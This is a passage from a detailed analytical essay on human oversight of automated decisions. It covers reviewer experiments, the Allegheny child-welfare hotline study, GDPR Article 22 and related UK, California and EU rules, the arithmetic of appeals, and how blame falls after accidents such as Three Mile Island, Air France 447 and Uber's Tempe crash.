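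Each professional then made 12 choices, each between two applicants. About a third of them worked without AI, a third saw the fair model's grades and a third saw the generic model's. The researchers told the last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate. They paid each professional according to how one of the chosen applicants had performed or repaid.

The professionals did not defer to the model. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the same experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports how rarely they followed it. Even when the model graded one applicant two points above the other, professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following the model.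 They followed the fair model no more than the generic one. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, and not automation bias.

Even so, the generic model's bias affected the professionals' choices. Working alone, they favoured women over men. With the fair model this difference disappeared, and with the generic model, which strongly favoured men, they discriminated against women. The generic model also led them to discriminate against Italians. These reviewers had authority and a warning, and they disagreed with the machine constantly, so they would easily pass Wagner's test of regular disagreement. A likely reason the bias still shifted their choices as a group is that it was consistent, while the professionals departed from the model for many different reasons, few of them related to correcting the bias.

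The experiment has limits as a model of real lending. The professionals earned about five euros each and would never meet the applicants. They also knew only the six characteristics per person that the generic model knew, so they had no independent facts with which to detect its errors. In interviews afterwards, 13 of them talked about their actual jobs. They said that they represented their employer's point of view and showed no wish to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule a system, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. They lacked feedback on their actions, as did Wiener's patient, who had healthy muscles but no sense of his own position.

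In another hiring experiment, participants followed the AI more closely. Researchers at the University of Washington asked people to pick three of five candidates for interview, first without AI and then with simulated AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. Four of the five candidates had equal credentials, and names and affiliations indicated their race. Participants' choices took on the bias of the recommendations (HCAMag, *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*). The task may explain the difference from the European result. When candidates are equally good on paper, a reviewer loses nothing by accepting the machine's choice and has no obvious reason to reject it.

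Reviewers can fail by agreeing too much or by disagreeing for the wrong reasons, and whether they improve the result depends partly on whether the person or the AI is better at the task. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, which found that people and AI together did significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses came in decision tasks. When the AI was better than the person, adding the person lowered performance, and when it wasn't, the combination did better than either alone. This doesn't mean that people did worse with AI than without it. But agencies tend to automate tasks that machines do better, where a reviewer is least likely to improve the result.

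Wilson and colleagues also object to the phrase "human in the loop". A remotely controlled machine has a loop, because the machine sends information to the operator and the operator sends instructions back. A system that makes decisions about people usually has no such return path. When people use the phrase to make a system sound safer than anyone has shown it to be, Wilson and colleagues call it "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing.

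### Green's survey of oversight policies

Lawmakers have mostly assumed that reviewers can do their job. Green collected 41 policy documents from around the world that call for human oversight of algorithms in government. Of these, 23 were laws or bills, eight were official guidance, and ten concerned risk scores in American criminal justice and child welfare. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 require officials to keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green asks whether any of these three approaches would work if officials followed it exactly.

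Green first finds that the evidence is against all three policies. A restriction on solely automated decisions is easy to satisfy by having a person approve each decision without properly reviewing it. Discretion gives officials the power to correct errors, but they often use it badly. In studies, including two that Green published with Chen in 2019, algorithmic advice could make people's predictions more accurate, but people typically misjudged when to depart from it and showed racial bias in how they used it. American judges regularly overrule risk scores. Green reports that they often do so to detain defendants whose scores supported release, and that they treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Under the guidance on meaningful involvement, reviewers should have the authority to disagree with the algorithm, understand the algorithm, and consider everything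 relevant. Green thinks that authority is insufficient, that understanding the algorithm doesn't help in practice, and that considering everything relevant is close to unattainable.

His second finding is that oversight policies sound reassuring, which allows governments to adopt algorithms they would otherwise have to improve or abandon. The policies also shift responsibility from the leaders who chose the system to the staff who operate it, as a later section discusses. Green cites a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS at sentencing. The court relied on the judges' discretion to guard against the score's faults, then upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that there is no reason to use a score that is acceptable only when it doesn't affect the sentence.

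The second finding does not depend entirely on the first. Even if reviewers were fairly good at catching errors, a government could still point to them to avoid questions about the system. But only the first finding bears on premise 3, and it is less secure than Green's wording suggests. Much of the evidence comes from controlled experiments, and *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* criticizes such studies for relying mostly on artificial checking tasks and indirect measures of success. The studies of judges are from real courts, but a judge who detains someone whose score supports release may know things the score leaves out, so not every departure from the score is a mistake. The racial disparities are harder to explain in this way. Green leaves open how effective human oversight could become. He sees some promise in asking reviewers to reach a preliminary decision before they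 see the machine's, but he would rather have institutions justify the system publicly before anyone uses it, a proposal that belongs with advance limits.

### Call workers who corrected the machine

The best evidence against premise 3 comes from a fault in a system that was in use. Staff on the child-welfare hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20, based on how likely it is that the authorities will later remove a child from the home or receive another report. When the score for predicted risk of removal reached 18, the screen marked the investigation as mandatory, although staff could still decline it with a supervisor's approval.

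For a time the tool gave some wrong scores, mainly because database queries returned zeros instead of a family's history. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, calculated what the tool should have shown and compared this with what the staff did. They excluded calls that the law required staff to investigate and calls about families already under investigation, which left 11,802 reports.

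Staff paid attention to the tool. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after its introduction, but the share of the highest-risk reports they investigated rose from 58% to 71%. But they did not follow it blindly. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those whose score was too low and only about 30% of the rest. High-risk families were about as likely to be investigated when the fault had lowered their score by more than 12 points as when the screen marked them as mandatory. The results of the investigations suggest that staff were right to doubt the low scores. Among the investigated reports in that middle range, more than half of those with scores that were too low led the county to provide services, compared with 15% of the others.

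Staff were much less successful with scores that were too high. They clearly investigated such reports less often only in the highest band. They investigated 66% of all the reports that the screen marked as mandatory, and 57% of those that it marked by mistake because of a software fault. What the caller had said surely justified some of these investigations. But workers were also pushed towards investigating because they needed a supervisor's approval only to decline, and because wrongly dismissing a report may leave a child in danger. An alarming call can also show that a low score is wrong, but it is hard to imagine a call that shows a child is safe.

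The study also used a corrected score as its benchmark, which is itself only a prediction, and many of the errors were small. De-Arteaga and colleagues worked from past records, so they could not vary the conditions to see what made the difference. Still, these were trained people making serious decisions, and they corrected errors that nobody had told them about. Green mentions the study in half a sentence and contrasts it with another in which an algorithm's errors made experts' judgements worse. De-Arteaga's study deserves more weight, because it examines the kind of office his policies are meant for.

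De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for the result. The staff had heard the call and could open the county's own records, which still showed the correct history when the tool was reading zeros. They had time to look, and they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, so they knew how to read the records without it. The European recruiters and lenders had none of this independent information, and the clerk with two mismatched income figures had no more information than the system.

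The hotline also handled far fewer cases than the invented agency, which sends out 20,000 notices a week. Even if all 11,802 reports had arrived in the 17 months after the tool's introduction, the whole hotline would have received about 23 a day. The computer could not speed up the work, because the pace depended on how often the public called. The tool also advised staff on a decision they were already making, instead of giving them a finished one to approve.

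The advantage of having done the job without a score may not last. Staff who joined the hotline after August 2016 have always had one on the screen, and De-Arteaga and colleagues do not know whether they would notice the same mistakes.

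## What the law counts as human involvement and a chance to contest

Quasi-automation, in Wagner's sense, can be a way around legal safeguards that apply only when no human takes part in a decision. If this workaround succeeds, a nominal reviewer can leave people worse off than no reviewer, because the reviewer corrects almost nothing and the reviewer's sign-off removes their right to demand a proper review.

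Shoosmiths' *Humans in the Lead* (2026), a law firm's report for London Councils, notes that human review has two roles in UK data protection law. It helps determine whether a decision is "solely automated", and organisations must also provide it to comply. Human review has the same two roles in EU law. Both bear on premise 3, since the first concerns review before a decision takes effect and the second is often an appeal afterwards.

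### Article 22 of the GDPR

*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) sets out three conditions a case must meet to fall under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied in the EU since May 2018. There must be a decision about a person, it must be "based solely on automated processing", and it must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way. If the tenant whose city refused her help with rent lived in the EU, her case would appear to meet all three. A system refused her, nobody looked at her form, and refusing a social benefit has a legal effect.

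EU regulators read the article as a prohibition with three exceptions. An organisation may make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own suitable safeguards. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, need explicit consent or a substantial public interest. Other articles require organisations to disclose that they make such decisions and give "meaningful information about the logic involved".

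Whether the article applies depends largely on the word "solely". Read literally, the word would exclude any decision that a person had signed. In guidelines adopted in 2017, the EU's data protection authorities rejected that reading and required human involvement to be more than a token gesture. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, summarised the test in 2019. Reviewers should not apply the system's recommendation routinely. They must have the "authority and competence" to go against it, and must weigh it against all the available data and other relevant factors.

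This test covers several of Wagner's criteria for nominal review, including authority, qualifications and information, but it omits time, the first of them. It also leaves unclear whether the clerk who sees two conflicting income figures must telephone the employer, although only the call would reveal the mistake. She is competent, she may overrule the system, and she has considered all the data on her screen. Whether she must do more depends on how broadly "other relevant factors" is read.

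The ICO wanted organisations to flag reviewers who routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its output, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019). Those reviewers' decisions may then count as solely automated. Requiring both signs is sensible, since frequent agreement alone proves little.

### The Uber and Ola rulings

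In three linked judgments on 4 April 2023 about drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola Cabs, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had to decide what counts as human involvement. In one case, Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, which cost them much of their income, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. The drivers wanted to know how Uber had reached these decisions. Their right to an explanation of the logic depended on whether the decisions were solely automated.

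Uber replied that a team in Kraków had reviewed them. The lower court had accepted this, but the court of appeal found on the evidence that the reviews were "not… much more than a purely symbolic act", as quoted by Fountain Court (2023), a set of barristers' chambers. Three of the four drivers succeeded, according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*.

The court based its ruling on what Uber could show about its reviewers' work. This is a considerable strength of the test, since a driver in London cannot find out what someone in Kraków did with his file. If companies only had to assert that a review took place, the test would catch very few of them. But a finding that Uber failed to prove meaningful review leaves other companies unsure how much review would be enough.

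The other two judgments concerned decisions with no obvious point at which a person could approve them. For the second Uber case, WageIndicator lists requests for information about the system that matches drivers with passengers, the prices Uber quotes in advance and drivers' average ratings. It records that the Ola drivers asked about a "fraud probability score", an earnings profile and the allocation of journeys. A company that allocates rides continuously could hardly have a person review every allocation first, so for these systems information and a means of challenge matter more than prior review.

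In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 under Article 22 and a provision on informing people, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, reports that software deactivated accounts between 2018 and 2022 without any human review, and that Uber has appealed. Uber denies that it ever automated permanent deactivations and says that only 126 drivers across Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021, according to the Greek news site Newsbeast's *Ολλανδία*. The fine is much larger than anything that followed from the 2023 rulings, but the alleged violation is simpler, because a regulator can more easily establish that nobody reviewed a decision than that somebody reviewed it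 badly.

### Newer tests in Britain, California and the EU

The UK has written the regulators' test of meaningful human involvement into statute. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026 (Erskine-Fox, 2026, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*). A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The Act also replaced the general prohibition with a more permissive system, under which organisations may automate most significant decisions if they inform people, let them make representations, and give them access to human intervention and a way to contest the result. This should weaken the motive to hire someone merely to sign off on decisions, although a signature could still save the cost of providing those safeguards.

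ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a draft of the new guidance, gives five criteria for meaningful involvement. The person should:

- review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

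The reviewer should apply these criteria to every decision before it takes effect, and the organisation should keep a record of how the reviewer was involved. Designing the system doesn't count as involvement. Neither does spot-checking, because it leaves some decisions unchecked.

The invented debt agency's 20 reviewers can either check 4% of its notices properly or look at every notice for 1.8 minutes. Checking the sample would tell the agency much more about its error rate. But the draft guidance has a rule against relying on spot checks, so the other 96% of notices would be solely automated. If the reviewers looked at every notice, the agency could at least argue that they had been involved in all of them. That argument ought to fail, since nobody can weigh the relevant facts in 1.8 minutes, but the draft contains no figure that would settle the matter. The honest course would be for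 the agency to accept that its notices are automated, provide the safeguards and use its reviewers for sampling.

The draft's definition of "decision" may also leave out some simple systems. A decision must involve some evaluation or analysis of personal information, and merely applying a rule that a human has already set doesn't count. The ICO's example is a shop that has decided which payment cards to accept. Refusing a benefit whenever two income figures differ also applies a fixed rule, so it might escape the safeguards. The ICO would probably resist this reading, since it lists refusals of housing support among decisions with legal effects, but the boundary is unclear. The guidance is also unfinished. Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reported that the final version was due in summer 2026, but ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on AI and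 automated decisions as forthcoming in November.

California's privacy regulator has adopted rules on "automated decisionmaking technology" that businesses must follow from 1 January 2027. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in significant decisions, such as those about lending, housing, employment and healthcare. The rules do not apply to decisions with human involvement, which the regulations define by three requirements. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision, must analyse the output along with any other relevant information, and must have authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. This test is close to the European one, though its first requirement is more specific about the reviewer's competence.

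Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, by contrast, applies to "high-risk" systems whether or not their decisions are solely automated. These include many systems that assess people for benefits or credit, and having a person sign off on decisions does not by itself exempt a system. Makers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override their output, and stop them. A separate article requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

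Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025), by the legal scholars Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto, objects that these duties assume almost superhuman overseers. The objection is reasonable, given the evidence in Green's survey. But even an excellent overseer can't help if nobody can interrupt the system, and the Act at least makes the manufacturer responsible for that problem.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* reports a May 2026 deal to amend the Act, and the amendment entered into force on 27 July. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the duties for high-risk systems now begin on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

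In a separate proposal in November 2025, the European Commission sought to recast Article 22 of the GDPR as a list of circumstances in which organisations may automate decisions, and to clarify that the contract exception can apply even when a human could have made the decision. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian labour interests in Brussels, objected that this would abandon the general ban. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, also read it as a move away from prohibition.

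National governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, seem to have been unconvinced by the change to Article 22. The Council's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) went to delegations in February, and EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that the Council's draft appeared to have dropped the change. The draft is only a negotiating position, and the Council and the European Parliament still have to agree on a text. In October 2026, Rijo still described Article 22 in its existing form.

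### What the tests leave unmeasured

None of these tests sets a minimum time per case, a maximum workload or an expected rate of disagreement. TechDispatch's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor, advises organisations to give reviewers enough time, but it expressly offers no legal interpretation.

There are good reasons not to set a single minimum review time in a statute. Checking someone's age may take ten seconds, while checking a disputed income may take a morning, so any minimum would be too long for some cases and too short for others.

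Regulators could still ask for staffing figures and weekly notice totals without setting a universal standard. For the invented agency, these would be enough to show that reviewers have 1.8 minutes per notice, whatever their authority or training. The ICO's proposed records of how a person was involved might provide some of this information, but a record that a trained officer approved a notice would not show that the same officer approved 999 others that week.

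EPIC (2026), an American privacy organisation, argued in its response to the draft guidance that the UK test leaves a loophole where a person presses a button but the system makes the meaningful decisions. This seems too pessimistic about the wording, because the ICO does not count a click made without examining the case as meaningful involvement. The objection is stronger as a prediction about enforcement, because someone who receives a refusal cannot tell whether the reviewer considered the case or just clicked, and may have no reason to complain that the reviewer never read the file.

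### Laws that require a clinician

Several American states regulate health insurance more directly by specifying who may deny benefits. *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age?* (Khan, 2026) describes a new Washington law that requires a physician to review any algorithmic decision that would deny a healthcare benefit. A 2025 Texas law prohibits using algorithms to deny such benefits.

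Other states specify what the clinician must do. Under California's Senate Bill 1120, which took effect in January 2025, only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. That person must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. Arizona's House Bill 2175, which took effect in mid-2026, requires the medical director to review a denial individually and exercise independent medical judgement, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation.

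These laws concentrate review on refusals, where mistakes hurt patients most. They also require a reviewer who could have made the decision without the machine, as the hotline staff in Allegheny County could. They set standards for qualifications, evidence and independence, but no minimum review time or maximum number of cases per day. A physician who approved a denial after a few seconds would break California's rule in substance, but the insurer's file might look much the same as if the physician had spent half an hour on it.

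Some bills that Khan describes address the causes of nominal review more closely. One California bill would require employers that use algorithmic recommendations in hiring, firing or promotion to have a human reviewer gather independent evidence about the worker, which would supply facts the machine may lack. An earlier version of another California bill, on critical infrastructure, would have prohibited performance targets that push workers to accept a model's recommendations. Some weaker bills exempt a business from disclosing its use of AI if any human has reviewed the document, so even a cursory look can be enough to avoid disclosure.

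### Appeals

An appeal relies on the person harmed by an error to find it. This has an advantage over internal review, because that person often knows facts that no reviewer has. The tenant, for example, knew what she had earned, and the clerk would have had to ask her. Appeals also need far fewer staff than checking every decision, because most people who receive a correct decision have little reason to complain.

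People can contest a decision only if they know it was made. A refused tenant gets a letter, but a driver who gets fewer good journeys may never suspect that a score is responsible. According to Rijo, most people discover an automated decision by asking an organisation for the data it holds on them, which they have little reason to do unless they already suspect something. They also have to understand the decision well enough to dispute it. The EU's Court of Justice made this easier in February 2025 by ruling that organisations must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. A company that claims a trade secret must put the claim to an authority or a court rather than simply refuse to answer.

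Delay can make a challenge useless even for someone who understands the mistake. EPIC points out that people have to gather evidence and wait for a reply, perhaps without housing or food support in the meantime, and that an applicant wrongly rejected for a job cannot get it once someone else has it. The Uber drivers had the support of a campaigning organisation and still needed two courts to establish what information the company owed them. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that six months after they won, the court found that Uber had not complied and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day. In the EU, online platforms may remove material automatically as long as qualified staff take part in handling complaints, but Verfassungsblog questions whether a review at that stage can prevent the harm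 of a wrongful removal.

A rough calculation shows how these obstacles combine. Suppose that 70% of the people who receive the invented agency's 1,000 wrong notices each week suspect an error. Half of them find out how to appeal and can assemble the evidence, and 40% of that half appeal instead of paying. The agency then receives 140 justified appeals. If 80% succeed, it cancels 112 wrong notices and the other 888 stand. Even a perfect tribunal would correct only 28 more. Simpler letters, or a rule that nobody has to pay while an appeal is pending, would probably do more good.

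Medicare Advantage shows the same pattern on a large scale. These private insurance plans provide public health coverage to older and disabled Americans, and often require approval before treatment. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 50 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2023* (2025), from the health policy research organisation KFF, found that insurers wholly or partly denied 3.2 million requests in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of the denials, and 81.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part. The figures cover decisions by both people and machines, so they are evidence about appeals but not about automation. The state laws on clinicians mostly do not apply to these plans, which are governed by federal law.

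It is tempting to conclude that four out of five denials were wrong, but the figures do not establish this. The error rate among all denials is

*e* = *a* · *s* + (1 − *a*) · *u*

where *a* is the share appealed, *s* is the share of appeals that succeed, treating each success as the correction of an error, and *u* is the unknown error rate among denials that nobody appealed. The first term is 0.117 × 0.817, or about 9.6%. If every unappealed denial was correct, the overall error rate was therefore 9.6%, and if every one was wrong, it was about 98%. The appeals alone cannot narrow this range.

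People with strong cases, or with doctors willing to do the paperwork, are more likely to appeal a denial, which suggests that *u* is lower than 81.7%. A successful appeal also does not always mean that the original denial was a mistake, since the doctor may have supplied a document missing from the first request. On the other hand, patients who are too ill or confused to appeal may have had valid claims.

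Only a review of denials, whether or not they were appealed, can settle the matter. The inspector general of the US health department did such a review in a 2022 report on Medicare Advantage plans, using a sample of denials from one week in June 2019. Reviewers concluded that 13% of the denied requests for prior approval had met Medicare's coverage rules. This figure should not be combined with KFF's in one calculation, because the two cover different years and define error differently. But 13% is much nearer to the bottom of the range than to 82%. Applied to 3.2 million denials, that rate would still mean more than 400,000 wrongful refusals in a year.

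When many appeals succeed, an insurer should sample the denials that nobody appealed. If it only pays the people who appeal, the fault that caused the denials can remain, and appeals can keep succeeding at the same rate every year. A low success rate isn't reassuring either, because it could mean that the decisions are good or that the appeals office repeats the original check on the same records.

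### Cases that nobody sees

Many systems have several stages, and an early automated step may decide which cases a person examines. In *Is That Your Final Decision?*, Binns and Veale (2021) consider how Article 22 applies to such systems and argue that a process with generally adequate human input can still be automated for some of the people in it. Suppose that software ranks 1,000 job applicants and a manager carefully reads the top 50 applications. The manager makes a real decision about those 50 people, but the ranking is final for the other 950, even though the employer can truthfully say that a manager chose whom to interview.

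Binns and Veale identify four further complications. It may be unclear whether the decision lies in the ranking, the cut-off at 50 or the eventual job offer. It is also uncertain whether a step is significant because of what it could do to anyone or only because of what it does to a particular person. An early step can rule out an outcome that the person deciding later would have preferred. And lawyers who focus on the final step may overlook the automated ones before it. Binns and Veale doubt that courts and regulators can find an interpretation that is clear, fair and consistent across realistic cases. The EU's Court of Justice has since partly resolved where the decision lies. It held in SCHUFA that a credit score can itself be the decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

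The ICO found the same problem among British employers in *Meaningful human involvement*. Most employers described their recruitment software as support for human decisions, because hiring managers saw the scores and selected the candidates. But managers with many applications looked closely at the high scorers and were unlikely to examine the rest. In one case study, the software marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review them all but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers those rejections solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button.

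This casts doubt on what organisations report about their own oversight of AI. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of the guidance's likely effects, cites government research in which 84% of organisations using AI said they check its output and only 2% reported no oversight. The recruiters could have given the same answer in good faith. Their mistake also affects rejected candidates, because an employer who believes a person made the decision has no reason to tell them that they may contest an automated one.

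The invented debt agency would face this problem if it adopted the automated checker, its most effective remedy for lack of staff. Nobody would see the notices that the checker passes before they went out. Under the ICO's approach, those notices are solely automated and their recipients are entitled to the safeguards. If the agency described its whole process as human-reviewed, recipients could not tell this from the letter.

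## How responsibility stays with a name

The letter refusing the tenant help with her rent carried the name of an official who had never seen her form. According to Premise 4, law and organisations go on naming someone in this way. They usually do, but the person they name may be blameless, one of fifty who contributed, or someone the tenant can never reach. These situations have separate terms, which people often use interchangeably.

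The term "responsibility gap" dates from 2004 and means a harm that nobody can fairly be blamed for. Matthias's *The responsibility gap* introduced it by applying the link between blame and control to machines that learn. The operating manual for an ordinary machine sets out what the machine will do, which passes control from the maker to the user. Someone who burns down a house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

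A learning machine upsets this arrangement because it changes its own rules while it runs. Matthias imagines lifts that learn from the traffic in an office tower and leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an expensive meeting. The manufacturer might be able to prove that average waiting times will fall in the long run, but could not have predicted this wait. Matthias argues that supervision doesn't solve the problem when the machine has better information than its supervisor or works too fast for anyone to follow. Remote clinics, for example, would need a diagnostic machine only if they had no expert who could check every result.

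Matthias's "responsibility gap" describes fewer administrative decisions than the term's popularity suggests. A person wrote the rule that refused the tenant, and anyone at the office could have read it. Matthias also dismisses statistical knowledge, because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best does not rule out a particular error. But someone deciding whether to run a system needs this kind of figure. A manager who knows that 5% of 20,000 weekly notices are wrong has foreseen 1,000 wrong notices a week, even if she cannot tell which ones.

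In a moral crumple zone, by contrast, the wrong person takes the blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, took the name from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the system's reputation. The city would create a moral crumple zone if it gave a clerk two minutes and the same two income figures that the system had, then disciplined her for approving the tenant's refusal.

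The problem of many hands arises when many people contribute to an outcome but none does enough to answer for all of it. In the rent case, an employer reported wages twice, a programmer assumed that tax records are right, a manager accepted the test results, and a finance department cut the appeals staff. The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem in a 1980 article on public officials and argued that they can still be held responsible for their own contributions. Helen Nissenbaum extended the problem to computing in 1996. Elish notes that Nissenbaum listed it with three other barriers to accountability: bugs, blaming the computer, and companies that own software without accepting liability for it.

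In *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility*, Kropp and Renner (2026) go further than Thompson. They discuss a wristband that warns a child with obsessive-compulsive disorder when his stress is rising. His therapists depend on parents, technicians and data processing that they barely understand. Kropp and Renner conclude that responsibility arises from the whole network and cannot belong to separate actors. They are right that the less coordinated such a network is, the less each participant knows about the others. But a person harmed by the network still needs somebody to give reasons and put things right, and Thompson's version at least lets her ask each official what he did.

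The writer Dan Davies uses "accountability sink" in *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024) for an arrangement in which the person harmed cannot reach anyone able to change the outcome. A passenger who has lost a seat on a flight can complain to the airline's staff at the gate, but the staff cannot alter the policy they are following, and the people who wrote it never hear the complaint. For Davies, people can be accountable for a decision only as far as they can change it. An accountability sink can exist even when someone is entirely at fault, such as an executive who designed the policy but whom the passenger cannot reach.

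| Pattern | Who is named | Who had control | Who pays | What the harmed person can obtain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility gap | The owner or operator, if anyone | Nobody, over the particular outcome | The victim, unless insurance or strict liability applies | Possibly money, but nobody to blame |
| Moral crumple zone | The nearest operator | Mainly designers and managers | The operator, through a lost job or a conviction | A culprit, and sometimes a settlement from the organisation |
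| Many hands | The organisation, or whoever signed last | Many people, each over a small part | The organisation, if a claim succeeds | Money and a set of partial explanations |
| Accountability sink | A department, or a policy | People the victim cannot reach | The victim, until someone senior intervenes | A reference number |

Most real cases combine several of these patterns, but the patterns are worth distinguishing because their remedies differ. Compulsory insurance, for example, would help someone harmed in a responsibility gap but not the disciplined clerk.

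### Two accidents and a prosecution

Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Workers clearing a blocked pipe accidentally cut off the water that carried heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut down as designed, and a relief valve opened but then jammed, so cooling water drained away. Backup water could not get through because maintenance staff had left valves closed after a test two days earlier. The control room had no direct reading of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

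Within two weeks of the Three Mile Island accident, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline blaming human error. Elish also quotes the presidential commission led by John Kemeny, which wrote that without "human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident. She reads this as contrasting human failure with working equipment, and she sees the operators as the crumple zone.

The commission's report supports Elish less than the headlines do. The commission faulted the plant's management and the federal regulator as well as the people at the controls. It also listed poor training, unclear procedures and a badly designed control room, and concluded that such deficiencies made an accident like this eventually inevitable. A similar valve had stuck open at an Ohio plant in 1977, where operators made much the same mistake, and nobody had passed the lesson on effectively. Elish acknowledges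 that the commission found systemic problems, and she shows that the public heard a simpler account than the investigators gave.

Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft switched to a mode without its usual protection against stalling. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up, but recovering from a stall requires lowering it. The two pilots' controls weren't linked, so neither could feel what the other was doing. The nose rose so far that the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze.

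French investigators attributed the crash to a combination of the sensors, the system's feedback, training and the crew's responses. Elish observes that American news stories concentrated on the pilots, and that one did not mention until its second half that Airbus already knew of the icing problem and had begun replacing the part. The crew's errors did help cause the crash. Elish accepts that the pilots had enough information to react, though she thinks years of monitoring a computer had left them poorly prepared to use that information. Airbus and Air France also stood trial in France for manslaughter. A court acquitted both in 2023, but the case went to appeal.

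Both cases rest on a small selection of press coverage, so they cannot establish how often operators take undeserved blame. Elish also limits her claim with a counter-example. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. The machine wrongly indicated that it had not delivered a dose, so technicians repeated the treatment. The press and plaintiffs blamed the machine and its manufacturer. Elish suggests that this was partly because the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already found the fault. The technicians also had no sign of trouble except patients' complaints of pain.

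If she is right, crumple zones should be more common after sudden, public accidents than in benefits or lending, where harm builds up over months and no single clerk is on camera. An unfairly refused applicant is more likely to encounter an accountability sink. The organisation may still blame a clerk internally, but no newspaper would report it.

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking down until just before the impact. Elish wrote about the crash before anyone was charged, but after the local police chief had said that Uber would probably not be at fault. She pointed out that Uber's software had misidentified Herzberg, and that the Volvo's own automatic brakes, which would probably have stopped the car, did not work while Uber's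 software was driving.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, published its final findings in 2019. The car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before hitting her but never correctly predicted her path, and Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also cut the number of people in each car from two to one, and its managers rarely checked the recordings of drivers. Even so, the NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's weak safety culture and Arizona's insufficient oversight among the contributing factors.

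Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging the company. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide the next year. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

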